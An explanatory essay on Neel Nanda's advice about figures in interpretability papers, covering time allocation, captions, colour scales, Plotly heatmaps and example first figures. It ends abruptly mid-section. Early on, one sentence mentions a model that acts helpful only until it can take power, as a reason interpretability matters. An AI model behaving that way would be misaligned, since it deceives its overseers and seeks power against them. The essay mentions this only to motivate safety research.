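# Neel Nanda's advice on figures in interpretability papers

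## What Nanda advises and why figures get so much of the effort

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and teaches newcomers to the field how to do research and write it up. He previously worked at Anthropic and as an independent researcher who reverse-engineered a small network and built tools and teaching material, according to *AI Interpretability*, a page for applicants to MATS, the training programme where he mentors. In a guide to writing machine-learning papers that he posted in May 2025, Nanda advises authors to spend as much time on their figures as on everything else in the paper apart from the abstract and introduction.

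Mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda described it in an interview with Robert Wiblin, uses a model's internals to understand it. The internals are its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its activations, which are numbers the model computes while it handles a particular input. This matters for safety because a helpful model and one that only acts helpful until it can take power may behave alike, so somebody has to look inside. For years the field aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from that goal and towards problems it could help solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic and gives as one reason a growing need to explain publicly why a model misbehaved. Under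 either approach, the raw results are mostly arrays of numbers too large to take in directly, which is probably part of why Nanda cares so much about figures.

MATS is a research training programme in AI safety that matches newer researchers with mentors. Its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that round, the largest so far, and MATS says it accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. Nanda runs his own stream. For the round with an August 2025 deadline, he planned to take about 32 people through five weeks online, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and then about eight of them through twelve weeks in person. In the in-person phase, each pair writes a paper and gets an hour and a half of his time a week. Some participants arrive with no interpretability experience. A written guide presumably saves a good part of each pair's weekly time with him.

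### The guide, and where figures stand in it

Nanda posted *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* on 12 May 2025. He bases the advice on supervising more than 20 papers and reading many others, some of which annoyed him, but he doesn't compare papers that followed it with papers that didn't. Most of his own papers are in mechanistic interpretability. He expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields, but finds it hard to tell how much. He also cares more about finding the truth than about getting into conferences, and admits that he has the freedom to do so. A footnote adds that he does not claim to follow the advice himself, especially in blog posts, which he much prefers writing.

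Nanda thinks the core of a paper is its narrative, by which he means one to three specific claims that fit a common theme, the evidence for them, and a reason for the reader to care. A claim might be that one method beats the alternatives on a given task by a given measure, or that a simple explanation accounts for much of a model's behaviour in some setting. He wants so few claims because readers seldom take away more than a few sentences, and if the author doesn't choose those sentences, the most important part may be lost. The experiments must support the claims well enough to convince a sceptical reader, and he prefers one experiment that is hard to dispute to several mediocre ones.

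Nanda then turns to figures and tables, which he calls "a key medium" for communicating experimental results, and he recommends diagrams for explaining ideas and claims. Elsewhere in the guide, he calls figures "incredibly important" and says clear graphs can separate a readable paper from "an incomprehensible mess". He doesn't treat figures as the core of a paper, though those lines and the rule about time could suggest that if read alone. On his account, a beautiful graph of a result that bears on none of the paper's claims would be a candidate for the appendix.

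Nanda advises authors to start with a bare list of claims, expand it into an outline of the introduction, and then outline the whole paper, including the figures they plan to make. Next they collect the key results, draw rough figures, and ask whether these convincingly support the narrative and what is missing. They then write the prose, and polish the figures last, while editing. Drawing rough figures early therefore helps authors test their claims, since an author who can't draw a graph that supports a claim finds this out while there is still time to run another experiment.

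Nanda's own paper on grokking needed both a diagram and experiments. Grokking is the sudden jump in which a network that seemed only to have memorised its training examples starts to get new ones right. The paper made two claims. The first was that he and his co-authors had fully reverse-engineered a tiny transformer (the standard architecture behind language models) trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round as on a clock face. They supported this by analysing the network's weights and activations and by intervening on it. The second was that the mechanism forms gradually, well before the sudden jump, which they supported with measures that tracked the mechanism during training. Nanda judges that a good diagram was critical to explaining the algorithm, because it was strange and the methods were new to nearly everyone. The diagram helped readers understand the first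 claim, but the evidence that it was true had to come from the experiments.

### The time rule

Nanda advises authors to spend about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He says a great many people see a paper's title, many read the abstract, some read the introduction or skim the figures, and occasionally someone reads the whole paper. He thinks the number of people who read a part, multiplied by the time each spends on it, is about the same for all four.

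He gives no figures for either quantity. The ones below are invented, to show how the product could come out level.

| Part of the paper | Readers (invented) | Minutes each (invented) | Reader-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Introduction | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Figures | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 33 | 30 | 990 |

Each part gets about a quarter of the attention the paper will receive. An author with 40 hours for writing would give ten to the figures, or two hours each if there are five. The abstract would also get ten hours, which is three minutes a word if it has 200 words. If everything else runs to 4,000 words, it gets nine seconds a word. The rule follows directly from the premise that a thousand people will read the abstract and 33 will read the other 4,000 words, though it sounds absurd when stated as time per word.

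But the premise depends heavily on how many people look at each part of a paper. If half as many people looked at the figures and the rest of the table stayed the same, the figures' share of attention would drop from 25 per cent to about 14. The split would also differ for an author in a small subfield, where most of the audience reads papers closely.

Nanda adds that he is "only half joking". In a footnote, he says that by the same reasoning the title should also get a large share of the time, since more people read it than anything else, but that he hasn't worked out how to spend 20 per cent of his time on a title. After an hour or so, more work barely improves a title, however many people will see it.

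The same problem affects the rest of the rule. Reader-minutes measure how much attention each part gets, but an author needs to know how much one more hour of work would improve that part, and this can differ a lot between an abstract and a set of graphs. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit from part *i* is A × c × ln(h), where A is its reader-minutes, h is the hours spent on it, and c is how strongly it responds to work. The logarithm means that each further hour adds less than the one before. The best division of a fixed number of hours then gives each part a share proportional to A × c. If A is equal for all four parts, equal time is right only when c is equal too. If c is twice as high for the figures as for each of the other parts, the figures should get 40 per cent of the hours and the others 20 per cent each. If an author's plotting code already produces clean graphs, c for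 the figures may be low, and the hours are then better spent on other parts.

People decide whether to keep reading partly by what they have just seen, but the table treats the number of readers as fixed. Nanda expects most readers to leave after the abstract unless something strongly compels them to stay. A good abstract or a striking figure can therefore add readers to every part that follows. The simple product leaves this out, so it understates the value of the early parts.

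So an author can't use the rule to decide whether figures deserve 25 per cent of the effort rather than 15 or 40. It works better as a correction to the habit Nanda complains about, which is treating writing as an afterthought and leaving it to the last minute. He typically recommends switching from research to writing a month before a conference deadline, and a quarter of that month is about a week for figures. Even half a week is far more time than figures get when an author exports the default plots the night before.

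### Which readers count

Bau Lab's *Week 11*, the paper-writing unit of David Bau's course on interpretability research, describes the audience similarly, as a "Readership Pyramid". Many people glance at the title, a moderate number skim the abstract, a moderate number look at the figures and captions, and a few read every word. The course thus treats looking at the figures as a separate level of reading, deeper than skimming the abstract and well short of reading the text, whereas Nanda groups people who skim the figures with people who read the introduction. Someone who skips the introduction knows only the abstract when they reach a figure, so the course advises making the figures and captions convey the main story without help from the text.

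Neither teacher counted readers, so their agreement on the rough order rests on their experience, and the order could be wrong for a particular paper. They disagree about whose reading matters most. Nanda's product gives every minute of reading the same weight, while Bau Lab calls the few who read every word the most important readers because they include the reviewers. Bau Lab's view suits its students, who are preparing a submission to a conference such as NeurIPS, where a handful of reviewers decide and about a quarter of papers get in. Nanda is writing with less concern for acceptance.

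If a minute from someone who reads every word counts three times as much as anyone else's, "everything else" in the invented table rises to about half of the total and the figures fall to about 17 per cent. But this understates the figures' share, because a reviewer who reads every word also studies the graphs, probably for longer than a skimmer does, and those minutes should count triple too. Bau's ranking is a good reason not to neglect the methods section, but a much weaker reason to spend less time on the figures.

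Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, a set of instructions for an AI agent that drafts machine-learning papers, credits Nanda with the idea of the narrative. It also includes the same four-way split of time, but as a plain rule without the joke. The reason it gives is different too: most reviewers form a judgement before they reach the methods. That may well be true, and it is a reason to take care over the early parts, but it doesn't support spending equal time on all four. It's also unclear what equal time would mean for software that can draft any section in minutes.

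Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that polished manuscripts now take no effort to produce, so fluent prose no longer tells a reviewer that the research is good. He proposes that reviewers judge a 1,500-word brief and leave machines to check an appendix of unlimited length. If he is right, polishing sentences earns an author less credit than it used to. Nanda's case for good writing still holds, because he wants readers to understand and remember the claims, and a reader may have only four minutes even when software drafted the text. Software can also write plotting code, so figures may come to need fewer hours than Nanda assigns them, but the author still has to decide which result the reader should see. Kostakos similarly argues that people still have to decide what is worth studying, even though machines can take over the mechanical middle of research.

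### What Nanda asks of applicants

Nanda's admissions process shows how much he values communication. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, a notice for the 2025 round, describes a research task that ends in a write-up and an executive summary. Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and allowed up to two more hours for the summary alone. He told them not to rush the write-up, and he listed clear writing first among the things he values, ahead of good taste and technical skill. He encouraged them to use language models for writing, as for anything else, but warned that he would reject documents that read like machine-made filler.

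That document matters a lot because Nanda's stream relies heavily on a work task and holds no interviews, according to a comment from him quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. A candidate who has found something interesting but explains it badly has no chance to clarify it in conversation.

Nanda also describes visualisation as part of the research itself, before there is a paper. On the MATS page for his stream, he describes the goal of interpretability as forming true beliefs about models, and says the main way to do this is "running experiments, visualising the results, and understanding their implications". At this stage, researchers draw graphs to find out what happened. These graphs often make poor figures for a paper because the person who drew them already knew what every axis and line meant.

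## Drawing a graph that shows one result clearly

Researchers draw most of their graphs for themselves. Nanda tells newcomers to interpretability to plot their data often and in many ways. He describes his own routine as running an experiment, plotting the result, staring at it, being confused, thinking of new hypotheses and starting again. In September 2025 he suggested making a new plot every few minutes at this stage, or faster, if the experiments run quickly. Researchers don't need to label these plots carefully, and wouldn't have time to at that pace.

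Nanda's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, which introduces his software library for looking inside models, contains a typical example. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to somebody. It should continue with "John". Nanda also runs the model on a version where John does the giving. He then copies the model's internal state from the first run into the second, one layer and one word position at a time, and measures how much of the preference for "John" comes back. He plots the results as a heatmap, a grid of numbers shown as colours, with layers down the side and positions along the bottom. The heatmap shows that the relevant information stays at the giver's name until layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the end of the sentence. The graph is titled "Normalized Logit Difference After Patching Residual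 Stream on the IOI Task" and its colour bar has no title, which was enough labelling for someone who had just written the experiment.

The notebook's graphs are also interactive, so Nanda could point at a cell and get its value. A paper's PDF doesn't allow this, so the author has to add anything learned that way as a label or leave it out.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of plot in *HeadVis*. HeadVis is an interactive tool from Anthropic for studying attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. It opens with a scatter plot of heads, and the user picks what each axis and the colour stand for, which suits someone who doesn't yet know what they're looking for. The researchers used it to find a head that tends to link a country with a city outside it. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities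 as belonging to one country, when one of the five is foreign. In 98 per cent of these, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. They then drew a heatmap of countries against cities, coloured by the similarity between what the head looks for at a country and what it finds at a city. The average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for all others, so the reader sees a dark diagonal without having to choose any settings.

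Nanda's favourite plotting library is Plotly, which is free and works from Python. He also lists Matplotlib and Bokeh as options for beginners. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he doesn't require any particular tool and mentions Plotly only to recommend two of its colour scales.

### From rough draft to finished figure

An example with invented results shows how Nanda's order of work, from outline to rough draft to polished figure, plays out. A researcher wants to know which parts of GPT-2 Small produce some behaviour, such as naming the right person in the milk sentence. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, and the researcher switches off each of the 144 heads in turn and records how far the model's score falls. (Nanda does this for one head in the notebook, and the model's error in predicting a test sentence rises from 4.00 to 5.45.)

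In the outline, one line is enough to plan the figure: "three late heads account for most of the effect; heatmap of all 144". A rough draft of the figure takes a minute or two. It may show sixty heads with modest effects instead of three with large ones, and then the claim has to change. Or the pattern may appear but be too weak to persuade a sceptic. Nanda suggests that authors who have time go back near the end of a project, when they know what would count as good evidence, and run a more decisive experiment, perhaps on more models or with larger samples. An author who has spent two days polishing the old figure will be reluctant to do that. In *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, the machine-learning researcher Chandan Singh also leaves cleaning up figures until everything else is in place.

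*Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by former MATS participants Chua and Hughes, covers an intermediate stage, when a researcher shows the week's results to a mentor. Chua at first spent a day or two on slides, and found that making them exposed problems with the experiments, such as a missing control or too few samples. This is another reason to draft figures early. A commenter on the post objects that nobody should spend an hour to save an audience five minutes, and that rough slides are fine. That seems right for a meeting with one mentor. But if an hour's work on a figure in a paper saves 250 readers half a minute each, it saves about two hours in total, and some of those readers would otherwise have given up.

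### Emphasis, labels and colour

Nanda wants authors to ask what the reader should take away before they draw a graph. He warns against putting an experiment's numbers into standard plotting software and keeping whatever comes out. The 144 numbers in the example could go into several graphs. A heatmap shows where in the model the important heads are. If the claim is that a few heads account for nearly all of the effect, wherever they are, a bar chart sorted from largest to smallest shows this faster. If the claim is that the effect comes from late layers, twelve bars with one total per layer may be enough. All of these graphs are accurate, so the choice between them depends on the claim.

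Nanda also asks how the experiment ties back to the paper's core claims and which parts of the result deserve attention. Plotting software usually gives each line its own colour, all about equally strong, so a reader faced with eight lines must work out which one matters. Nanda suggests making that line dark and the others pale and partly transparent, or giving all the others the same colour. Singh similarly suggests colouring only a few curves and leaving the rest grey. But if the claim is that a new method beats a baseline (the existing or simpler method), the reader has to see both lines clearly, so only the other six should be grey.

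Authors are bad at noticing what stands out in their own graphs because they already know where to look. *From zero to figure hero* (2024), a checklist for scientific charts, recommends a one-second test, in which the author mutes or removes anything that catches the eye at first glance but isn't the main point. Long titles, closely spaced axis marks and decorative patterns often fail this test.

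Nanda also suggests annotating the graph. A short label beside a sudden drop, such as "learning rate halved here", saves the reader from searching the text for an explanation. He asks for a clear legend too, though *From zero to figure hero* points out that a legend is sometimes unnecessary because the data are already labelled. If a graph has three well-separated lines, a name at the end of each is better than a legend because the reader doesn't have to look back and forth to match colours. A legend is better when the names would overlap, as they would with eight lines that cross and finish close together.

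The axes need titles, because a reader can't interpret a height without knowing what it measures. Chua and Hughes add that the label should make clear whether higher or lower is better. This often isn't obvious to anyone but the author. For example, higher is better for accuracy, but lower is better for loss, the error that training reduces.

Nanda wants axis titles and ticks large enough to read, and Singh recommends making text in a figure about the same size as the paper's text. Authors often get this wrong because they judge the graph on a large screen. If a graph 10 inches wide is shrunk to fit a text width of 5.5 inches, its 12-point labels print at 6.6 points. To match 10-point body text, the labels need to be about 18 points in the original, which looks far too large on the screen. Singh also recommends saving graphs in a vector format such as PDF, which stays sharp when a reader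 zooms in, unless there are so many data points that the file becomes huge.

Nanda's last rule about colour is not to use red and green to convey key information, because 4 per cent of people are red-green colour-blind. That number is about right for people of northern European descent, since the usual estimates are 8 per cent of men and 0.5 per cent of women. Rates are lower in several other populations. But most readers of machine-learning papers are men. If the share is four-fifths, the same estimates give 6.5 per cent, and a paper with four reviewers has about a one in four chance of getting at least one who is colour-blind. Many colour-blind people have a mild form and can tell a bright red from a bright green, but they may still struggle with two thin lines in muted shades.

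Authors are most tempted to use red and green together when showing good and bad results, because the colours already have those meanings. Blue and orange work just as well if labelled. An author who still wants red and green can add a second cue, such as a dashed line or a different marker, to keep the graph readable for colour-blind readers. Red is fine without green, and a table in Plotly's *Built-in Continuous Color Scales in R* marks the red-to-blue scale as colour-blind safe and the red-yellow-green one as unsafe.

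### A heatmap in Plotly

Nanda gives two rules for the colours of a heatmap. If the data are positive and start at zero, the scale should run from white at zero to dark at the maximum, for which he recommends Plotly's "Blues". If the data include both positive and negative values and zero is a meaningful neutral point, zero should be white, for which he recommends "RdBu", which runs from red through white to blue. Choosing "RdBu" doesn't by itself make zero white, though he doesn't mention this.

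Suppose the effects of the 144 heads run from −0.15 to 0.60, with most close to zero. A positive effect means the score falls when the researcher switches the head off, so the head was helping. A negative effect means the model does better without the head.

By default, Plotly stretches the colour scale over the range of the data (Plotly, *Continuous Color Scales and Color Bars in Python*), so the lowest value gets the first colour and the highest gets the last. A value's position on the scale is (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest). For zero this is 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2, which is well inside the red part. White is the middle of the scale, which here is an effect of 0.225. The great majority of heads, which do nothing, therefore appear red, and a head with a substantial effect appears white.

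The remedy is to tell Plotly where the middle is:

```python
px.imshow(effects, color_continuous_scale="RdBu", color_continuous_midpoint=0,
          labels={"x": "Head", "y": "Layer", "color": "Drop in score"})
```

Here `px` is Plotly Express, the library's simpler interface, and `effects` is a grid with one row per layer and one column per head. The last argument labels both axes and the colour bar. With the midpoint at zero, Plotly widens the range to make it symmetrical, from −0.60 to 0.60, and the colours change as follows.

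| Effect of the head | Position by default | Colour by default | Position with midpoint 0 | Colour with midpoint 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 | Darkest red | 0.375 | Pale pink |
| 0 | 0.2 | Strong red | 0.5 | White |
| 0.225 | 0.5 | White | 0.69 | Light blue |
| 0.60 | 1 | Darkest blue | 1 | Darkest blue |

(The white is really a very pale grey. The mapping program QGIS uses the same family of colours and lists the middle one as 247 out of 255 for each of red, green and blue.)

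No head is dark red any more, because the most harmful head has a quarter of the effect of the most helpful one. Its colour should be fainter, even if that leaves the darker reds unused.

Plotly's *Built-in Continuous Color Scales in Python* explains that scales with a neutral colour in the middle, such as "RdBu", are meant for use with an explicit midpoint. It also says that "RdBu" appears by mistake among the scales for one-directional data, and that the developers have left it there so that old code keeps working. Someone browsing that list could easily pick "RdBu" without learning about the midpoint.

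The midpoint can also fail silently. According to Plotly, setting the limits of the colour range by hand, with `range_color` or `zmin` and `zmax`, overrides it. Setting them by hand is useful when two heatmaps sit side by side and the same colour should mean the same number in both. The limits then have to be symmetrical, for example `range_color=[-0.6, 0.6]`.

Nanda avoids the problem in his own TransformerLens notebook, which begins with a short plotting function that uses "RdBu" with the midpoint at zero for every heatmap, so he doesn't have to remember to set it. The function does this even when the data are all positive, where his later advice would call for "Blues". That does much less harm than using "RdBu" without a midpoint, because the red half goes unused and the graph runs from white to blue.

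"Blues" is right for quantities that can't fall below zero, such as attention. At each word, a head divides its attention among that word and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to one. By default, Plotly gives the palest colour to the smallest number in the grid, so 0.3 can look like zero. Setting `zmin=0` prevents this. An author could also use "Blues" for the 144 heads by plotting the size of each effect without its sign. That would suit a claim about which heads matter at all, but a head that hurts the model would look the same as one that helps it by the same amount.

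### How much to put in one graph

Nanda thinks one graph can often hold a fair amount of information, for example through the size, shape and colour of the markers in a scatter plot. Singh tells authors to choose one message for each figure, remove whatever distracts from it, and split any figure that has several. Their advice conflicts less than it seems to, because Nanda is talking about how much data a graph shows and Singh about how many messages it has, and one message can need a lot of data.

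Suppose the researcher claims that the late heads with large effects are the ones that attend to people's names. This claim relates three quantities, so it is better to show them all in one graph. A scatter plot with one dot per head can show layer on the x-axis, effect on the y-axis and attention to names as colour. With three separate graphs, the reader would have to match 144 dots across them. Using one graph doesn't break Singh's rule either.

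Suppose the author also has a measure of how early in training each head formed, and shows it through the size of the dots. The measure may be interesting, but the claim doesn't depend on it. Readers are also poor at comparing the areas of small circles, and they will spend time wondering what the sizes mean. Singh's rule is the better guide here, and the extra measure should have its own graph or go in the appendix.

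Singh's rule is probably the safer default for the main text of a paper. Most people who see a figure are skimming, and an author who has worked with the data for months will overestimate how much a new reader can absorb. However, conference papers have a page limit, and splitting one full-width graph into two half-width graphs makes the text smaller, so each graph may have a simpler message but axis labels that are too small to read.

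Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, coined the word "chartjunk" for elements that a reader doesn't need or that get in the way, such as shadows behind bars or a legend that repeats the axis. Authors can delete these without much thought, but deciding which data to delete is harder. An author who has tested a model on 20 tasks might plot only the average, which works if the claim is about overall performance. If the claim is that the method helps on every task, plotting only the average leaves out the evidence for it. A sentence is better than a graph if the author has cut so much that one sentence could convey what's left.

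Chua and Hughes recommend using at most three to five colours in a bar chart on a slide, typically for the model before the change, a control and the model after it. A commenter replies that more is fine. Neither gives evidence, and the right number surely depends on whether the colours show an order. Twelve shades of one colour are easy to follow for twelve layers in order, because the reader only has to notice that darker means later, but twelve unrelated colours for twelve methods are hard to follow. Singh recommends graded shades for curves with a natural order.

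An author who is unsure whether a graph needs an element can remove it and check whether a colleague can still read the claim off the graph. Plotly's `text_auto` option can print the value in every cell of a heatmap. For the 144 heads, this would add 144 numbers, nearly all close to zero. The claim was about three heads, so only those three need labels.

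## Writing the caption and choosing the first figure

Even with good axis labels, a new reader can't tell from the heatmap of the 144 heads what the score measures, how many sentences the researcher tested, or what the pattern is supposed to show. The author can explain this in the caption. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda asks authors to give context on what the figure shows, the nuance and intended interpretation, and the key technical detail. Ideally, a reader would understand everything from the figure and its caption, "though this is ambitious". Later in the guide, he says the author should at least tell readers where in the text to look.

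An author in a hurry might put this under the heatmap:

> Effect of ablating attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

"Ablating" means switching off, and a reader who knows the word still learns little that isn't on the axes. Here is a stronger version, again with invented numbers:

> GPT-2 Small relies most on three attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, to name the right person. Each cell shows how far the model's score falls when we replace one head's output with its average. The score measures how strongly the model favors the right name over the wrong one, averaged over 500 sentences. The intact model scores 3.5. Blue heads raise the score, red heads lower it, and white heads make no difference. Replacing any one of the top three heads lowers the score by 0.40 to 0.60, while replacing any other head lowers it by at most 0.23.

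The first sentence states the question behind the experiment for readers who opened the paper at this page. The second defines a cell and includes the detail about the average, which specialists will want because setting a head's output to zero can give different results. Readers can use the 3.5 to work out that a drop of 0.60 is about a sixth of the score. The colours are named so that readers don't have to work out whether a positive drop is good or bad. The last sentence gives the takeaway and the numbers that support it.

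Writing that last sentence also forces the author to be exact. In the outline for this figure, the researcher claimed that three late heads account for most of the effect. But the researcher switched off one head at a time, which shows only which heads matter most individually. Measuring their combined effect would require switching off all three at once. An author who captions the figure "Effect of ablating attention heads" can easily miss this.

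### Whether a caption should interpret the result

In *Paper writing tips / nitpicks*, Singh says captions should only describe the data, and the main text should explain what the results mean for the paper. He gives no reason, but the rule seems reasonable because a reader who reads the author's conclusion first may see it in the graph whether or not it's there. An interpretation also tends to rest on several experiments, while a caption usually describes only one.

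Maxwell Forbes gives the opposite advice in The PhD Metagame's *How to Get Your Paper Accepted*. He tells authors to describe the figure first and end with the takeaway, meaning what the reader should think about it. This saves readers from guessing the point, and he suspects that most future readers will look only at the figures. He isn't worried about including interpretation, because he thinks scientists read everything skeptically anyway. When he returned to one of his own complicated tables after a few years, he had forgotten what it was meant to show, but the caption had a takeaway labeled in bold. He allows exceptions, such as a set of example outputs where he left the takeaway out because it felt forced.

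Forbes illustrates his advice with a paper that reviewers scored 2.5, 3 and 3 out of 5 at one conference in 2019, and 4, 4.5 and 4.5 at the next. In between, he rewrote the captions, but he also changed the title, abstract, introduction and first figure, and added baselines, so nobody can tell how much the captions contributed.

In *Research Paper Release Checklist* (2022), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security, asks only that captions be understandable "in near-isolation". He built the checklist largely from his own mistakes, and he re-reads every caption before release, partly to check that a late edit, such as renaming a method, hasn't made it wrong. In *How to win a best paper award* (2026), he goes further and tells authors to state the interpretation. His model caption for a simple bar graph is "Our method performs 3% better than all prior methods." He considers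 a figure too complicated if its author can't sum up the takeaway in one sentence.

Michael Black, a computer-vision researcher, also wants the caption to state the takeaway, where to look and what the colours mean. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Writing a good scientific paper*, he compares the figures to "a paper within the paper". He also warns students against using results to sell a method, so he would presumably reject a takeaway that reads like an advertisement.

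Most of these researchers side with Forbes, but they are all giving opinions. *How Do Captions Affect Visualization Reading?* (2022) similarly complains that publishers' caption guidelines often lack experimental support. There is at least one relevant experiment. In *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions* (2021), Kim, Setlur and Agrawala had 219 people mark the features that stood out in 43 line charts. They then showed 2,168 other people one chart each, with one of nine captions or none, removed it, and asked for the main points. Because the researchers chose the captions and kept the charts the same, they could measure the captions' effects.

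Captions that only named the quantity and the period had no detectable effect on which points people reported, compared with no caption. When a caption named a particular feature, people were generally more likely to report it. But if that feature was inconspicuous, they still reported the chart's most prominent feature more often than the captioned one. Adding outside context, such as blaming a peak in mortgage rates on runaway inflation, helped somewhat.

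This partly supports Forbes. The captions that had no effect repeated the axis labels, and Singh's rule allows an author to describe far more than that. Kim and colleagues also tested what people remembered from single-line charts, a much easier task than understanding an interpretability result. Their finding about inconspicuous features is probably the most useful for authors, because it suggests that a good caption can't make up for a graph that draws attention to the wrong thing.

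The best rule is probably to put a takeaway in the caption if the reader can check it against the graph. "The model relies most on three heads in layers 9 and 10" can go in the caption because the reader can see the three dark cells. The graph alone can't confirm that "GPT-2 Small has a dedicated circuit for keeping track of people", so that claim belongs in the text with whatever other experiments support it.

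### Two kinds of Figure 1

Forbes gives the first figure a fifth of the writing time, as much as he gives everything after the introduction. He adapted this from a rule he attributes, third-hand, to Don Geman, and says it was normal for him to make ten drafts of a Figure 1.

For the first figure, Nanda's guide recommends either combining several key graphs or drawing a diagram that gives people a rough sense of what happens in the paper. He says the diagram should catch people's eye as the first image in a Twitter thread about the paper. That is a sensible test, because someone scrolling through a feed sees the image small, with a sentence or two of text, and decides within seconds whether to stop. They also need to understand the figure once they stop, and Forbes wants a Figure 1 to make sense even without its caption.

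His own paper was about describing the differences between photographs of animals. In the rejected version, the first figure showed two comparisons with no clear link, and a non-expert would see only owls in one row. In the accepted version, both comparisons start from the same photograph, and labels mark how hard each comparison is and how detailed its description is. The reader can see that the wording depends on how alike the animals look.

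One of Nanda's examples of combined graphs comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2 language models and trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts latitude and longitude from the model's activations. They did the same for the dates of events. Figure 1 plots the predictions, with places at the top and events at the bottom, and the places form a map of the world. The figure works because readers know what the world looks like and can judge the result without studying an axis. Reporting the same result as an R² of about 0.91 has much less impact. The caption ends by noting that every point comes from the test set, which addresses the objection that the probe memorised the places.

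But the caption opens with "Spatial and temporal world models of Llama-2-70b", which readers can't check against the graph. Gurnee and Tegmark are more careful in the text, where they write that such representations "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model" and that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. People who look only at the figures see the bold phrase without these qualifications, which is a good argument for Singh's rule.

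Nanda's other example of combined graphs comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which disputes the idea that a model represents every concept along a single line. Its Figure 1 has graphs for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. In each graph, the points lie in order around a circle. A circle doesn't fit on a line, so the reader can see most of the argument at a glance, and three circles are harder to dismiss as a coincidence than one. The caption is almost entirely description and refers the reader to a later section for the method. It also explains the colours twice, which Carlini's re-reading would probably have caught.

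The plain wording in Engels and colleagues' caption, "circular representations of days of the week", still holds after later work. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the positions between two days on the weekday circle mean anything, such as a time of day. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the representations behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring. A caption claiming that models represent time as a continuous loop would now be in doubt. Gupta and colleagues begin their own first caption with a bolded takeaway that sensitivity to small changes has seven minima, centred on the weekdays. The reader can count the minima in the figure, and the conclusion about separate states is in the text.

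### The grokking diagram

Nanda also includes a diagram of his own. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, the model showed grokking, a late jump in accuracy on the remaining pairs.

The diagram shows how the trained network adds. The network turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. For each possible answer c, it then rotates back by c and gives that answer a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the angle of rotation per unit. The right answer scores highest because the rotations cancel out.

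A clock face shows the idea with smaller numbers. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 means turning 270 degrees and then another 150, which ends at 60. The answer 2 means turning back 60 degrees, which returns to the start and scores 1. The answer 3 means turning back 90 degrees, which overshoots the start by 30 and scores 0.87.

The real network uses five values of w, but the caption describes only one. With 113 numbers and a single w, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If the network adds the scores from the five values that the authors found, weighting them equally, the right answer gets 5 and the next number along gets about −2. The extra values explain why the network can be so accurate, but leaving them for the text was a good choice because readers can understand addition by rotation without them.

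The caption still falls short of Nanda's ideal because it mentions embedding matrices and logits (the network's raw scores for each answer) without explaining them. The diagram also covers only the first of the paper's two claims. The second, that the mechanism forms gradually, needs a graph of training over time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety, has such a graph, and its caption follows Forbes's order. The caption identifies the two curves by colour, describes how one falls long before the other, and ends with the takeaway that the mechanism forms before behaviour changes.

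Singh wants an opening figure to motivate the approach and avoid methodological details. Black thinks an overview of the system rarely belongs on the first page, unless it is simple enough to draw as a cartoon, and generally prefers to show beautiful results or how current methods fail. Their advice doesn't count against the grokking diagram, because the rotations it shows are what Nanda and colleagues discovered. In many other machine-learning papers, a diagram of the mechanism would just show how the authors built their system.

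Nanda's other examples of good diagrams, which he chose to show different levels of effort, come from *Refusal is mediated by a single direction*, *CoT in the wild is not always faithful*, *Emergent Misalignment* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The heatmap of 144 heads would make a poor first image in a thread because at that size it is a mostly white square. If later experiments showed what the three important heads do, a diagram of them acting on the milk sentence would probably be a better Figure 1, with the heatmap as evidence in Figure 2.

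### Do titles, text and diagrams help readers?

In *Beyond Memorability* (2015), Borkin, Bylinskii and colleagues studied what people remember from 393 real visualisations taken from infographic blogs, news media, government reports and scientific journals. Each of 33 participants looked at about 100 visualisations for ten seconds apiece while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Participants later saw blurred versions of the visualisations they had recognised and described what they remembered, and experts rated the descriptions from 0 to 3.

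The average rating was 1.90 for visualisations with a title and 1.30 for those without. It was 1.99 when the designer had presented the main message in more than one way, for example by writing the conclusion above a bar chart, and 1.59 otherwise. These are correlations, as Borkin and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't add or remove text from the same visualisation. None of the science figures had titles, and people described science figures worst of all, perhaps because the subjects were harder. Some of the gap between titled and untitled visualisations therefore comes from comparing infographics with journal figures.

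Their ratings for repeated messages, split by source, show how much this kind of comparison can matter.

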